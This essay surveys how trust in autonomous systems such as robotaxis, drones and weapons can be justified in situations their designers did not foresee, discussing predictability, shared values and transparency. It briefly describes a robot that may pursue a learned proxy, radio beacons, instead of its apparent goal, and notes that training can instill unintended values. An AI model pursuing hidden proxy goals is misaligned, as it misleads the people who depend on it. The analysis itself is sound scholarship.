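# Trust in autonomous systems that meet unforeseen situations

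## Trust, autonomy and unforeseen situations defined

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include robotaxis, uncrewed aircraft, hospital delivery robots and some weapons. Their surroundings change from hour to hour, so designers cannot foresee every situation the systems will meet. Researchers who study trust in autonomous systems examine when people are justified in depending on them, and much of their disagreement is about unforeseen situations.

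A driverless car reaches a red light at a junction, and a police officer waves it through because of an accident further on. Most human drivers know that the officer's signal overrides the light, and they go. The car's software has to pick the officer out from the other people in the road, recognise that the gesture is meant for this car, and put it above the rule to stop at red, which almost always applies. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, count police instructions among the things that human drivers handle routinely but that will be hard for autonomous vehicles. The difficulty also arises in practice. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* covers a 2026 recall that followed a collision in which an officer directing a robotaxi had briefly dropped out of view.

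### Automatic and autonomous

In their 2017 position paper *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey describe automation as a sequence of operations under well-defined conditions. A traffic light that runs through a fixed sequence is automatic in this sense, and its designers could write down every state it can be in. An adaptive system also needs what Vassev and Hinchey call awareness, the capacity to work out which conditions hold.

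Harel and colleagues divide autonomous behaviour into five functions. Perception turns sensor signals into information, such as a person, an arm or a raised palm. Reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the surroundings, in which the officer is directing traffic and overrides the traffic light. Goal management selects the goals that matter now from a set that may conflict, and planning computes the actions to achieve them. Self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the planning over time through learning. On their account, a system behaves autonomously when it performs all five with little or no intervention from people or other systems. This test is strict enough that a robotaxi whose software changes only when the manufacturer sends an update arguably fails it, because it lacks self-adaptation.

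The car at the junction can fail in any of these functions, and the failures may look the same to a bystander. If the car doesn't move, it may have failed to detect the officer, classified her as a pedestrian, or recognised her but still given the red light priority.

Most researchers use a looser definition, which Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, take from a British research programme. It includes people in the system along with the software and the machine, and requires only that the whole system can act with little or no supervision. They also point out that designers of older machines could count on a qualified person to deal with anything unusual, whereas the developer of an unsupervised system has to argue that the machine will cope by itself.

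### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could do harm. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that justify this dependence. Passengers may trust a car more or less than it deserves. Reliance is behaviour, such as getting into the car. A passenger with no other way home may rely on a robotaxi without trusting it.

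In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. Operators sometimes trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The difference matters little here, because both definitions require uncertainty and something to lose. Lee and See's use of "automation" includes machines that make decisions, so their framework also applies to autonomous systems. They also explain that trust matters most in situations nobody planned for, because people fall back on it when a system is too complex to understand fully and when they must act in ways that no procedure covers.

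Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy the system is in the situation at hand. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse.

Lee and See give examples of both over-trust and under-trust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Kraus et al. (2019) note in *The more you know* that under-trust can also reduce safety, because a driver who distrusts the automation keeps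 driving manually even where the automation would drive more safely.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real dangers and goes off wrongly in 1% of safe moments, and that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. It will sound about a hundred false alarms for every true one, and its users will soon stop listening. Any device that warns of unforeseen situations has this problem, since such situations are rare.

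Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong at a particular moment. Lee and See add the idea of temporal specificity, the degree to which a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. A passenger who has taken two hundred uneventful rides may judge the car's usual driving correctly and still trust it far too much at the junction with the officer. Those rides are evidence about ordinary driving, and the main positions in this field disagree about whether trust based on them extends to the unlisted situation.

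### Three kinds of unforeseen situation

An unforeseen situation is one that the designers did not specify, test or include in the training data. Harel and colleagues show how quickly such situations arise even for a simple machine, a valet-parking robot. It may need to notice a child forgotten in the back seat or a pet asleep under the next car, or respond to someone running after it and shouting. Each case is easy to handle once someone has thought of it, but customers and regulators will want assurance about the cases that nobody has thought of yet.

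Some unforeseen situations involve an object or event that did not exist, or that nobody considered, when the designers built the system. Electric scooters, for example, were once new to systems trained on data from streets without them.

Far more unforeseen situations are new combinations of familiar things. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) likewise attributes unknown critical scenarios either to an unknown factor or to an unknown combination of known ones, such as heavy rain, glare, a slippery surface and a car cutting in. Twenty factors with five possible values each give 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, which is too many for any test programme to cover. Engineers also cannot test the factors one at a time and add up the results, because some hazards arise only from combinations. Hodge and colleagues describe an obstacle that causes a hazard only when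 other obstacles stand in particular places. The officer at the red light is another example of a new combination, since the car may have met thousands of red lights and thousands of people with raised arms.

In other cases the world has changed since training. If a government alters a traffic rule or a city repaints its lanes, behaviour that was correct last year can become dangerous even though the car hasn't changed. Autonomous systems can also cause such changes themselves. Harel and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers and pedestrians will take more liberties with driverless cars than with human drivers. Data from before the cars arrived would then no longer describe the traffic around them accurately.

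Engineers call an input to a learned component out-of-distribution when it is unlike the component's training data. The term overlaps with "unforeseen" but is narrower, because a hand-written rule can also encounter a case its programmer never imagined. Harel and colleagues hold that many of the problems they describe would remain even if every open question about machine learning were solved.

Vassev and Hinchey doubt that a system can adapt to every situation. Their grounds are nearly logical, since a human builder cannot prepare a machine for all the circumstances that the builder has not foreseen. Even if the builder prepares for some of them, the set may be incomplete, because the number of possibilities may be close to infinite. They propose two conditions for trust. Designers should fix a range of adaptation within which properties such as safety always hold, and only people may change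 that range. Autonomy should also be introduced in stages, starting where mistakes are less dangerous. They state that nobody can guarantee 100% safe autonomy, and that model checking, an automated search through every state of a mathematical model, cannot cover behaviour that nobody foresaw. Engineers can at best simulate randomly generated conditions and test.

The paper presents an argument but no measurements. Its own example shows how hard the problem is, because the self-driving car it describes follows sensible rules for situations that somebody has foreseen. The car slows to 20 miles an hour near a school and switches off its engine if the brakes fail close to pedestrians.

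### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers that deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed circuit. ISO 21448 would apply, for example, to a camera that works as built but cannot make out a hand against a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios into four categories, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it makes the vehicle behave hazardously.

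| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An officer in plain view waves traffic on, and tests show that the car obeys | Low sun behind the officer, which engineers know can hide the hand from the camera |
| **Unknown** | A gesture nobody has tried, which the car would read correctly | No example is possible: once someone writes it down, it is known |

Unknown scenarios are the hardest to assess. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but for unknown ones must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. If they know that low sun can defeat a camera, for example, they can measure how often it does and add a second sensor. For unknown scenarios, they can only drive or simulate a great deal of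 traffic, see what turns up, and estimate how much risk is left. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives one possible benchmark for that risk, an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics.

Sampling of this kind has several weaknesses. The risk posed by the scenarios in a cell depends on how often each occurs and how badly it ends, as well as on how many there are, so a team may remove hundreds of odd scenarios and still leave a deadly one. Developers do not know how many remain. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The sample also has to represent real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, conclude that only data from customers' own cars can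 achieve this. That is plausible for today's roads, but cars with human drivers cannot record how people will behave around driverless cars. The standard calls for reassessing the risk when traffic rules or surroundings change, so the evaluation never quite ends.

One way to reduce the number of unforeseen situations a system meets is to restrict where it may go. The operational design domain is the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which a system is designed to work. A shuttle that keeps to a dry campus at walking pace meets fewer surprises than a taxi in a city. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats inputs from outside this domain as an example of the known and unsafe, and inputs from outside the training data as an example of the unknown and unsafe. This pairing is helpful but imprecise, because the officer is well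 within the domain of any city taxi.

Conditions can also change too fast for a car to leave its domain in an orderly way, as when a dust storm suddenly covers a road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls for an acceptably safe response to this kind of sudden ejection from the domain. A system's fallback is the action it takes when it cannot continue safely, usually stopping or calling for help. Stopping can also cause harm, since a stationary car at the junction may block the ambulance that the officer is clearing the way for.

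Two kinds of checking recur throughout the field. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, and validation shows that the specification is right for the system's real use. If the specification reads "stop at every red light", the car that ignores the officer passes verification but fails validation. Hodge and colleagues match verification to known unsafe scenarios and validation to unknown unsafe ones. Harel and colleagues define validating a system's decisions as confirming that they are what its users would have wanted, which is hard to do for events that the users have not imagined either.

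Even ordinary rules are hard to specify exactly. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the British rule that an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, but does not settle how a machine should interpret it. Developers gather the results of both kinds of checking into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

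People may keep a role in the system's decisions. A person in the loop must approve an action before the system carries it out. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in to stop it. When a robotaxi halts at the junction and prompts a distant operator to decide whether it should obey the officer, the operator is in the loop for that decision. The industry calls such help remote assistance. A safety driver with a foot near the brake is on the loop.

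### Where the phrase comes from, and five answers

The phrase "trusted autonomous systems" comes from defence research. American military laboratories and advisers took up the subject of trust in the 2010s because commanders and crews would not use machines they did not trust, and Australia used the phrase to name a defence research centre. The United Kingdom then funded a Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme that covered driving, healthcare and disaster relief. Abeywickrama and colleagues brought together members of this programme for their paper. The word "trustworthy" shifts attention from the user's attitude to the machine's properties.

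Researchers and regulators give five main answers to the question of what would justify trust when the situation is on nobody's list:

- Predictable behaviour: people may trust a system if they can tell beforehand what it will do, even where its designers gave it no specific instructions.
- Understood reasons and values: people need to know why a system acts and what it gives weight to, a view that Heather Roff and David Danks have developed for autonomous weapons.
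- Proof with enforced limits: engineers should prove that certain harmful actions cannot happen, and back the proof with runtime assurance, a monitor that switches to a simpler, checked controller when the system is about to cross a limit.
- A measured safety record: a system earns trust by doing well over enough real use to include the heavy tail, the very many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up much of the risk.
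- Human control: a person must be able to approve, correct or stop what the system does, and must answer for the result.

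## The view that trust requires predictable behaviour

On this view, people are justified in depending on an autonomous system only if they can tell beforehand what it will do. People who share a road, a cockpit or a battlefield with a machine have to plan around it. A cyclist next to a robotaxi needs to know whether it is about to turn, and an infantry unit needs to know where an armed drone will and won't fire. Predictability matters even more in unforeseen situations, because nobody has agreed in advance who should do what.

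### Machines as teammates

Much of the case for this view comes from research on teamwork. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) treats mutual predictability as a condition of coordination, since each member of a team acts on expectations about what the others will do. The US National Academies apply the same standard to people and machines, holding that an intelligent agent has to be reasonably predictable to count as a team player.

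Researchers who study human-machine teams commonly set three requirements:

- Observability: people can see what the machine is doing. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the American research organisation MITRE, adds that this information must be good enough for people to intervene effectively.
- Predictability: people can rely on their expectations of the machine when they choose their own actions.
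- Directability: people can change what the machine does.

If an officer directing traffic can't tell whether a robotaxi has noticed her, she can't predict whether it will go when she waves, and she has to hold back the other traffic until she finds out. *How to make automated systems team players* recommends that designers show users what the automation is doing and what it will do next. It also reports that many human-machine teams perform adequately only because their human members are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. A team's good record may therefore owe a lot to human skill, and an unusual situation may require more skill than those people have.

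An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. A common cause is mode error, in which the user thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose an autopilot has one knob for setting a descent, either as an angle or as a vertical speed. A pilot who wants an angle of 3.3 degrees but overlooks the mode gets a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, that is about four times as fast as intended. The autopilot has followed its specification and would do the same every time, so its designer could have predicted the descent that surprised the pilot.

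Predictability depends partly on who is predicting. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood gives the example of a dog whose owner can easily foresee behaviour that baffles a stranger.

Some decisions also leave no time to watch a machine and correct it. In *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) imagines a missile attack on a destroyer whose Aegis air-defence system could fire by itself. The captain has set it to wait for permission, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. A captain must therefore decide beforehand whether to let the system fire, and so needs to know what it would fire at. Montgomery concludes that trust requires people to perceive a machine's actions as predictable, transparent and traceable. But a crew can perceive a machine as predictable and still be wrong about what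 it will do.

### What exactly has to be predictable

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. Predictions can be more or less detailed. Someone might predict the robotaxi's exact act, saying that it will move off two seconds after the officer waves and keep to the left lane. They might instead predict the range of its acts, saying that it will either wait or creep forward at walking pace, and will never accelerate towards a person. Or they might predict only the outcome, that it will get through the junction without hitting anyone.

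These predictions can come apart, and chess shows how far. In the Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to compare players, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, this gives 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should collect about 91 points in 100 games. With a lead of 800 points, the figure is about 0.99. Yet the weaker player cannot name the moves that will bring this about. Anyone who could name all of them in advance could play them, and would be just as strong. The roboticist Alan Winfield called the moves of AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players at the board game Go, beautiful but puzzling in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017).

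The chess forecast holds only while the rules stay fixed, because a rating summarises past games played under the same rules. If pawns could also move backwards, a grandmaster would adjust, perhaps badly at first, but a program that searches only the old moves would overlook some of its opponent's replies and might lose to a club player. The formula would still give 0.91, because it uses only the difference between the two ratings. The officer who overrides a red light changes the rules in much the same way, during the drive.

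Chess is also an unusually easy case because nobody has to coordinate with the stronger player. Passengers in an autonomous car may be content to know that nearly every trip ends safely, but a cyclist beside it needs to know whether it will turn now, and a success rate over thousands of trips is little help with that. A regulator is often most interested in the range of things the car might do. The teamwork argument therefore supports requiring more detailed predictions than a chess rating provides.

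*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends predicting outcomes such as safety and performance, often without predicting the system's full behaviour. It argues that anticipating every step is impractical and may be undesirable when people want a system to produce things they couldn't produce themselves. This reasoning applies better to a program that writes marketing speeches than to a self-driving car in traffic.

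### Consistent machines, uncertain effects

Armed forces face the same problem with higher stakes. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) examines what predictability means for military AI and how much of it a weapon needs in a given use. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the study's findings that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that how well operators can anticipate a system depends on the machine, the environment and their understanding of the system.

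A system's technical consistency is different from the predictability of its effects in a given place. Engineers can measure consistency on a test range by checking whether the system responds to the same conditions in the same way. Predicting its effects also requires knowing what is in the place where it will operate.

Wood's example of anti-radiation missiles shows that a weapon can behave consistently without its effects being easy to foresee. Such a missile generally locks onto the strongest radio source within its search area and destroys it, and it cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Its users can easily foresee the effect if they fire it at a lone radar in a desert. The missile behaves just as consistently near a city, but to foresee the effect there, its users would have to know every transmitter in the area and which will be strongest when the missile arrives.

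More complex systems add further difficulties. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, among a system's parts or between autonomous systems in a swarm, can create feedback loops with unintended effects. Taddeo and colleagues argue that even a system with no design errors can produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen when it went into service. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the concern to large language models used to advise military commanders. It describes their behaviour as hard to predict even when they work as designed, and lists novel operational conditions among the circumstances in which they are especially likely to invent facts or identify patterns that aren't there.

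### Narrowing the domain, and what it costs

The practical remedy is to narrow the operational design domain until the people responsible can foresee what the system will do there. Operators can limit a weapon's location, surroundings, payload or functions. *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why some existing weapons with autonomous functions are easier to anticipate than newer ones. Their users know roughly where the weapons will apply force and are close enough to notice a change and switch them off. The targets are also simple, such as incoming projectiles.

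Restriction works only if failures follow a pattern that somebody has found. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's depends on fog, so a simple formula predicts either quite well. Two more need a formula that combines both factors. The last two show no simple pattern and may have no pattern at all.

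Suppose a car makes equal numbers of trips on straight and winding roads, and completes 95% of the straight ones and 30% of the winding ones, or 62.5% overall. An operator who keeps it off winding roads raises its success rate to 95% but gives up half the trips. If another car also completes 62.5% of its trips but fails without any discernible pattern, restricting the roads it uses does not raise its success rate.

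There is little direct evidence on how much usefulness developers give up for predictability in practice. In the interviews reported in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), one developer said the team had cut some functions to make its system more predictable and had so far been able to explain every faulty result. This is one person's account, and it includes no measure of what users lost. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure.

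The remedy has a more serious weakness in unforeseen situations, because an operator can rule out only conditions that someone has thought of. Winding roads can be excluded because someone has noticed that they cause trouble, but a formula based on bends and fog does not include police officers. A narrower domain makes surprises rarer, often much rarer, but it does not help anyone predict what the system will do when one occurs.

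### Predictably bad, and usefully surprising

A system can also be predictable and bad. A landmine predictably explodes under whoever steps on it. Wood writes that anti-radiation missiles "predictably misbehave" when people fire them where civilian transmitters are operating, and he blames the people who fired them. That seems fair, since they could have known better. So predictability by itself gives people reason to trust a machine only if the behaviour they predict is acceptable. If it isn't, they have reason to keep the machine away from places where it would behave that way.

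*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a set of remarks at a conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, goes further and states that a focus on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. It also points out that predictability requirements are open to interpretation. For instance, a government could claim to have met one because its weapon responds consistently on a test range, while critics meant that commanders should be able to foresee the harm to civilians.

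The other main objection is that people buy autonomous systems to respond in ways that nobody scripted. If engineers could specify the right act for every situation, an automatic machine would be enough. The ethicist Wendell Wallach told states discussing a UN weapons convention that greater intelligence and machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall (2016). A rule that every act must be predictable would then exclude some of the most capable systems. Predictability can also be a weakness, because an enemy who knows how a drone reacts, for example, can set a trap for it.

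Defenders of the predictability view can reply that only the limits of behaviour need to be predictable. Rescuers who send a drone into a collapsed building don't need to foresee its route if they know that it will stay inside the building, keep below a certain speed and come out before its battery fails. Predicting these limits is easier than predicting each act, and the drone remains free to find a route that no one would have suggested.

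The reply is a good one, though some limits are much easier to keep than others. The drone can measure its own speed, but to obey "never endanger a survivor" it must recognise a survivor under rubble, and it may fail to do so in exactly the unfamiliar cases that cause concern. (Whether engineers can guarantee such limits mathematically is a separate question.) Limits on a system's acts also don't fully determine the effects, as the robotaxi that stopped in the ambulance's way shows. And the cyclist still wants to know which of the permitted acts the car will choose.

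### Restriction or prohibition

The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that unpredictable machines fall under this ban. Wood replies that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who clears the sand will get better results from it than a novice. On this view, if a weapon fails in a crowded town, that is a reason to keep it out of towns, but he suggests that it might still be permissible to send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, within a fixed area and for a short time.

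Wallach draws nearly the opposite conclusion and calls for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. He regards autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably, and thinks only exhaustive testing can reveal whether a given system will. Such testing is very costly or impossible, and every correction or added feature requires more of it. Testing cannot keep up with a system that keeps learning. This also worries Winfield, because current safety certification assumes that a system never changes. Wallach then multiplies the probability of a bad event by its consequences, so unpredictability that some states might accept in a machine gun becomes intolerable in a submarine with nuclear missiles.

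Their disagreement is largely about whether users can know in advance which conditions will make a weapon fail. Armies have long known that sand jams rifles, so Wood's restriction is easy to state for rifles, but they may not know which conditions will make a learned system fail. Wood answers that opacity does not make a system unreliable, since soldiers rely on combat dogs without knowing how the dogs make decisions. But a handler has worked with the same dog for a long time, while a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight.

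Wood is right that unreliability in one setting does not justify a ban in every setting, and a trench with known boundaries is a much easier case than a town. His argument is less useful when the setting changes after launch, for example when civilians take shelter in the trench. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) similarly faults a draft UN text for relying too much on current testing and oversight to deal with unpredictability. Spazian and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that weapons that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are probably neither feasible nor lawful, but that constrained autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be both.

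Any such permission leaves some unpredictability. Taddeo and colleagues say users should reduce the resulting risk to a level "as low as reasonably practical", and should accept less risk when the possible consequences are more serious. They concede that this approach alone will not identify all the risks.

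## The view that trust requires knowing the system's reasons and values

People regularly depend on one another in situations that neither of them planned for. A patrol leader who sends a comrade round the back of a building doesn't know what she will find there or how she will deal with it. He depends on her because he knows that she wants the patrol to get home and that she won't shoot at a family sheltering in the yard. Some researchers hold that people need similar knowledge of an autonomous system before they can justifiably depend on it in situations its record doesn't cover.

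### Knowing what and knowing why

Roff and Danks (2018) develop this view for autonomous weapons in *Trust but Verify*. They have a fairly advanced machine in mind. Their slides for a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe it as selecting and attacking targets without an operator, responding to changes in context, and planning beyond its immediate goal. Roff and Danks expected such weapons in the near future and doubted that any existed yet.

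Roff and Danks begin their argument with ordinary equipment. To trust a truck, a soldier needs to know only what it will do, and can learn that by using it. The truck's behavior has a purely mechanical explanation. They call this thin trust and limit it to known contexts. For example, a driver can infer little from a truck's record on roads about how it will handle a swamp.

Soldiers need more than this from each other, because the battlefield changes quickly and training can't cover every situation. A soldier may never have seen a comrade face anything like the current situation. But people act for reasons, and thick trust rests on knowing a comrade's reasons well enough to work out roughly what she would do in a new situation.

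Soldiers can't count on knowing what an autonomous weapon will do, because it can do something new even in a familiar place. They also can't assume that it acts for the same reasons as a comrade, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Suppose a robot has carried every casualty to safety in exercises. Soldiers would naturally infer that it values the lives of the wounded, but it may only have learned to head for the radio beacons worn by the people playing casualties. Both explanations fit everything the soldiers have seen, so they won't find out which is right until someone with a broken beacon is hit.

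Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy can mean less trust, at least for near-future weapons. They distinguish planning from learning, so the loss of trust should depend on which kind of autonomy a machine has. A machine that plans but doesn't learn may pursue fixed goals by unexpected means, though its designers can still state those goals. A machine that learns may also change its priorities, so an explanation that was right last month may now be wrong.

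In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks applies the point to AI more widely. He argues that explanation and transparency are valuable because people need them to trust a system in surprising circumstances, where they have to know what it prioritises and which actions it can take. He gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. Its commander doesn't know in advance how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. The commander can often accept not knowing the route, but has to know whom the robot will treat as an enemy.

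This argument is conceptual and does not rest on surveys of soldiers. Its weakest step is the inference from knowing a system's reasons to expecting it to act well. A soldier who cares about civilians may still shoot one whose phone he mistakes for a pistol. Danks himself says that developers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily ones that recognise which context they are in. He also describes how a few pieces of tape can make a driverless car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit. The car may give stop signs enough weight and still drive through the junction. People who know a system's values therefore also need evidence that it can recognise when those values apply.

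### Handlers, joint training and procurement

Roff and Danks propose three possible routes to trust and suggest that armies may need them all. One is to give the weapon a specialist handler, as military dogs have. The handler would learn the weapon's dispositions over a long period, and the rest of the unit would rely on the handler's judgement. Software updates are a problem for this proposal, as they are for Wood's comparison with combat dogs.

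They also suggest that the whole unit train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. This training mainly shows soldiers what the weapon does. Soldiers can learn why it acts that way only from exercises in which different priorities would lead to different actions, such as one with a broken beacon.

The remaining proposal is to change how armed forces develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff says that even the best autonomous machine will not be used as its designers intended if the organisation's culture and its operators' training aren't ready for it.

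Some of this has since entered official policy. British defence rules published in November 2024 require suitably qualified staff, understandable systems and assessment throughout a system's life, according to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for people who develop military AI. It is unclear whether such rules produce the understanding that Roff and Danks want. *Trust or Bust*, a systematic review by Cools and Maathuis (2024), still describes the trustworthiness of autonomous weapons as a critical issue.

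### Computing trust from shared values

Other researchers have tried to turn the idea into something a machine can calculate. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, start from Roff and Danks's distinction and give each kind of trust its own term:

trust = α × (trust from past behaviour) + β × (trust from knowledge of the other agent)

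Here α and β are weights. If there is no past behaviour to go on, the first term is zero and only knowledge counts. The knowledge they consider is knowledge of values, meaning the things that matter to an agent when it carries out a particular action. Agent A's trust in agent B is then the number of values they share, minus the number of A's values that conflict with something B values:

|V_A ∩ V_B| − |V_A ⊥ V_B|

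Suppose a commander values protecting civilians, obeying orders, speed and stealth. An autonomous supply vehicle values protecting civilians, obeying orders, caution, saving fuel and keeping its cargo dry. They share two values, but caution and saving fuel both conflict with speed. Each party's trust in the other is the number of shared values minus the number of its own values that conflict with the other's. The commander has one such value, speed, so the commander's trust in the vehicle is 2 − 1 = 1. The vehicle has two, so its trust in the commander is 2 − 2 = 0.

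The method also covers delegation, where the trust score depends heavily on whose values it includes. For example, a customer asks a carpenter for a red chair, and the carpenter has to find a painter. A cautious carpenter counts only the values that all three share, while a bold one counts any value that the painter shares with either of the others. Both subtract every conflict the painter has with the customer or the carpenter. A carpenter who ignores the customer counts only his own agreements and conflicts with the painter. In a worked example by Chhogyal and colleagues, the same third party scores −1 under the cautious rule, 0 under the bold one and 1 if the intermediary ignores the original customer.

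Counting also treats all values as equally important. A weapon that shared nine minor values with its commander and conflicted with him only over the lives of civilians would score 8. The score would rise if someone split one shared value into two. Chhogyal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out preferences among values, and suggest comparing how the two agents rank them. They also assume that programmers have written each agent's values into it explicitly and that other agents know them for certain, which they call quite a strong assumption. Finding out what a machine's priorities are is most of the problem when it has learned them from data.

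### Showing people what the system is doing and why

*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) focuses on what people need to know. It defines transparency as communication that gives people and machines shared awareness of the situation and shared intent, and divides it into several categories. The table applies five of them to the robotaxi at the red light.

| Category | What people should learn | At the junction |
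|---|---|---|
| Intention | The system's purpose and priorities, and how it is meant to treat people | The car puts an officer's directions above the traffic light |
| Task | What it is doing now, how far it has got and whether it has made a mistake | It is waiting to cross and has missed one signal |
| Analytic | How it reaches decisions and why it might go wrong | It identifies officers partly by uniform, so it may overlook one in plain clothes |
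| Environment | What it senses and which conditions limit it | Low sun is weakening its camera |
| Teamwork | Who is responsible for what, and when control changes hands | A remote operator will decide if the car remains unsure |

Intention comes closest to Roff and Danks's "why". Lyons and colleagues recommend teaching people about a machine's intention early, because they expect this to help people make sense of the machine when they are uncertain. They would also leave most analytic detail to training, since it could overload an operator during a demanding task. But information about the environment has to arrive as conditions change.

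In addition to explanations, they want people to watch the machine in varied scenarios, including some with conflicting goals or ethical dilemmas, and see whether it keeps to its declared intentions. Trainers would help a lot at first, perhaps by slowing the exercise down or asking trainees why the machine departed from its stated purpose, and less as trainees improved. Difficult scenarios are useful because priorities that lead to the same action in easy cases may lead to different actions in hard ones. But trainers can only test the scenarios they think of, so they won't test for a broken beacon if they never imagine one.

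Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how an explanation can change trust without making a machine more trustworthy. Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot guide people to a meeting room in a virtual world, then offer to lead them to an exit when an emergency occurred. People who had seen the robot make navigation errors on the way to the room tended to decline. Their trust did not recover if the robot explained or apologised for its errors straight after making them, but it recovered completely if the robot gave the same message just before they had to choose. Only the timing differed, so the recovery had nothing to do with better navigation.

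### Agents that can be inspected

Some systems offer firmer evidence of their reasons, because the program stores those reasons as separate items. A belief-desire-intention agent, a design that Chhogyal and colleagues draw on, stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. Chen and Barnes, whose work Lyons and colleagues summarise, propose showing an operator such information in layers: the agent's desires and intentions, then its beliefs and the conditions behind them, then its predictions.

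For the car that stays put at the junction, a display like this could show whether it had missed the officer, misclassified her or ranked the red light above her signal. Engineers would repair each fault differently. They can also use mathematical methods to check the decisions of such an agent.

But much of a modern system isn't built this way. Lyons and colleagues note that people can naturally follow some representations, such as decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of explicit tests. Neural networks, which were already among the most promising methods in 2017, are much harder to follow. A car may combine readable goals with a neural network that supplies its beliefs. Its engineers can then see that it classified the officer as a pedestrian, but not why.

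Developers of large language models try to make a model's reasons known by publishing the values they want it to have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a 2026 revision of the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The revised document is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimal harm, honesty, support for human agency, and care. Mowshowitz points out that these often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases. That is a serious fault if the purpose is to help people anticipate behaviour in unforeseen situations. Training may also produce values other than the ones OpenAI intends.

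### Can a machine be trusted at all?

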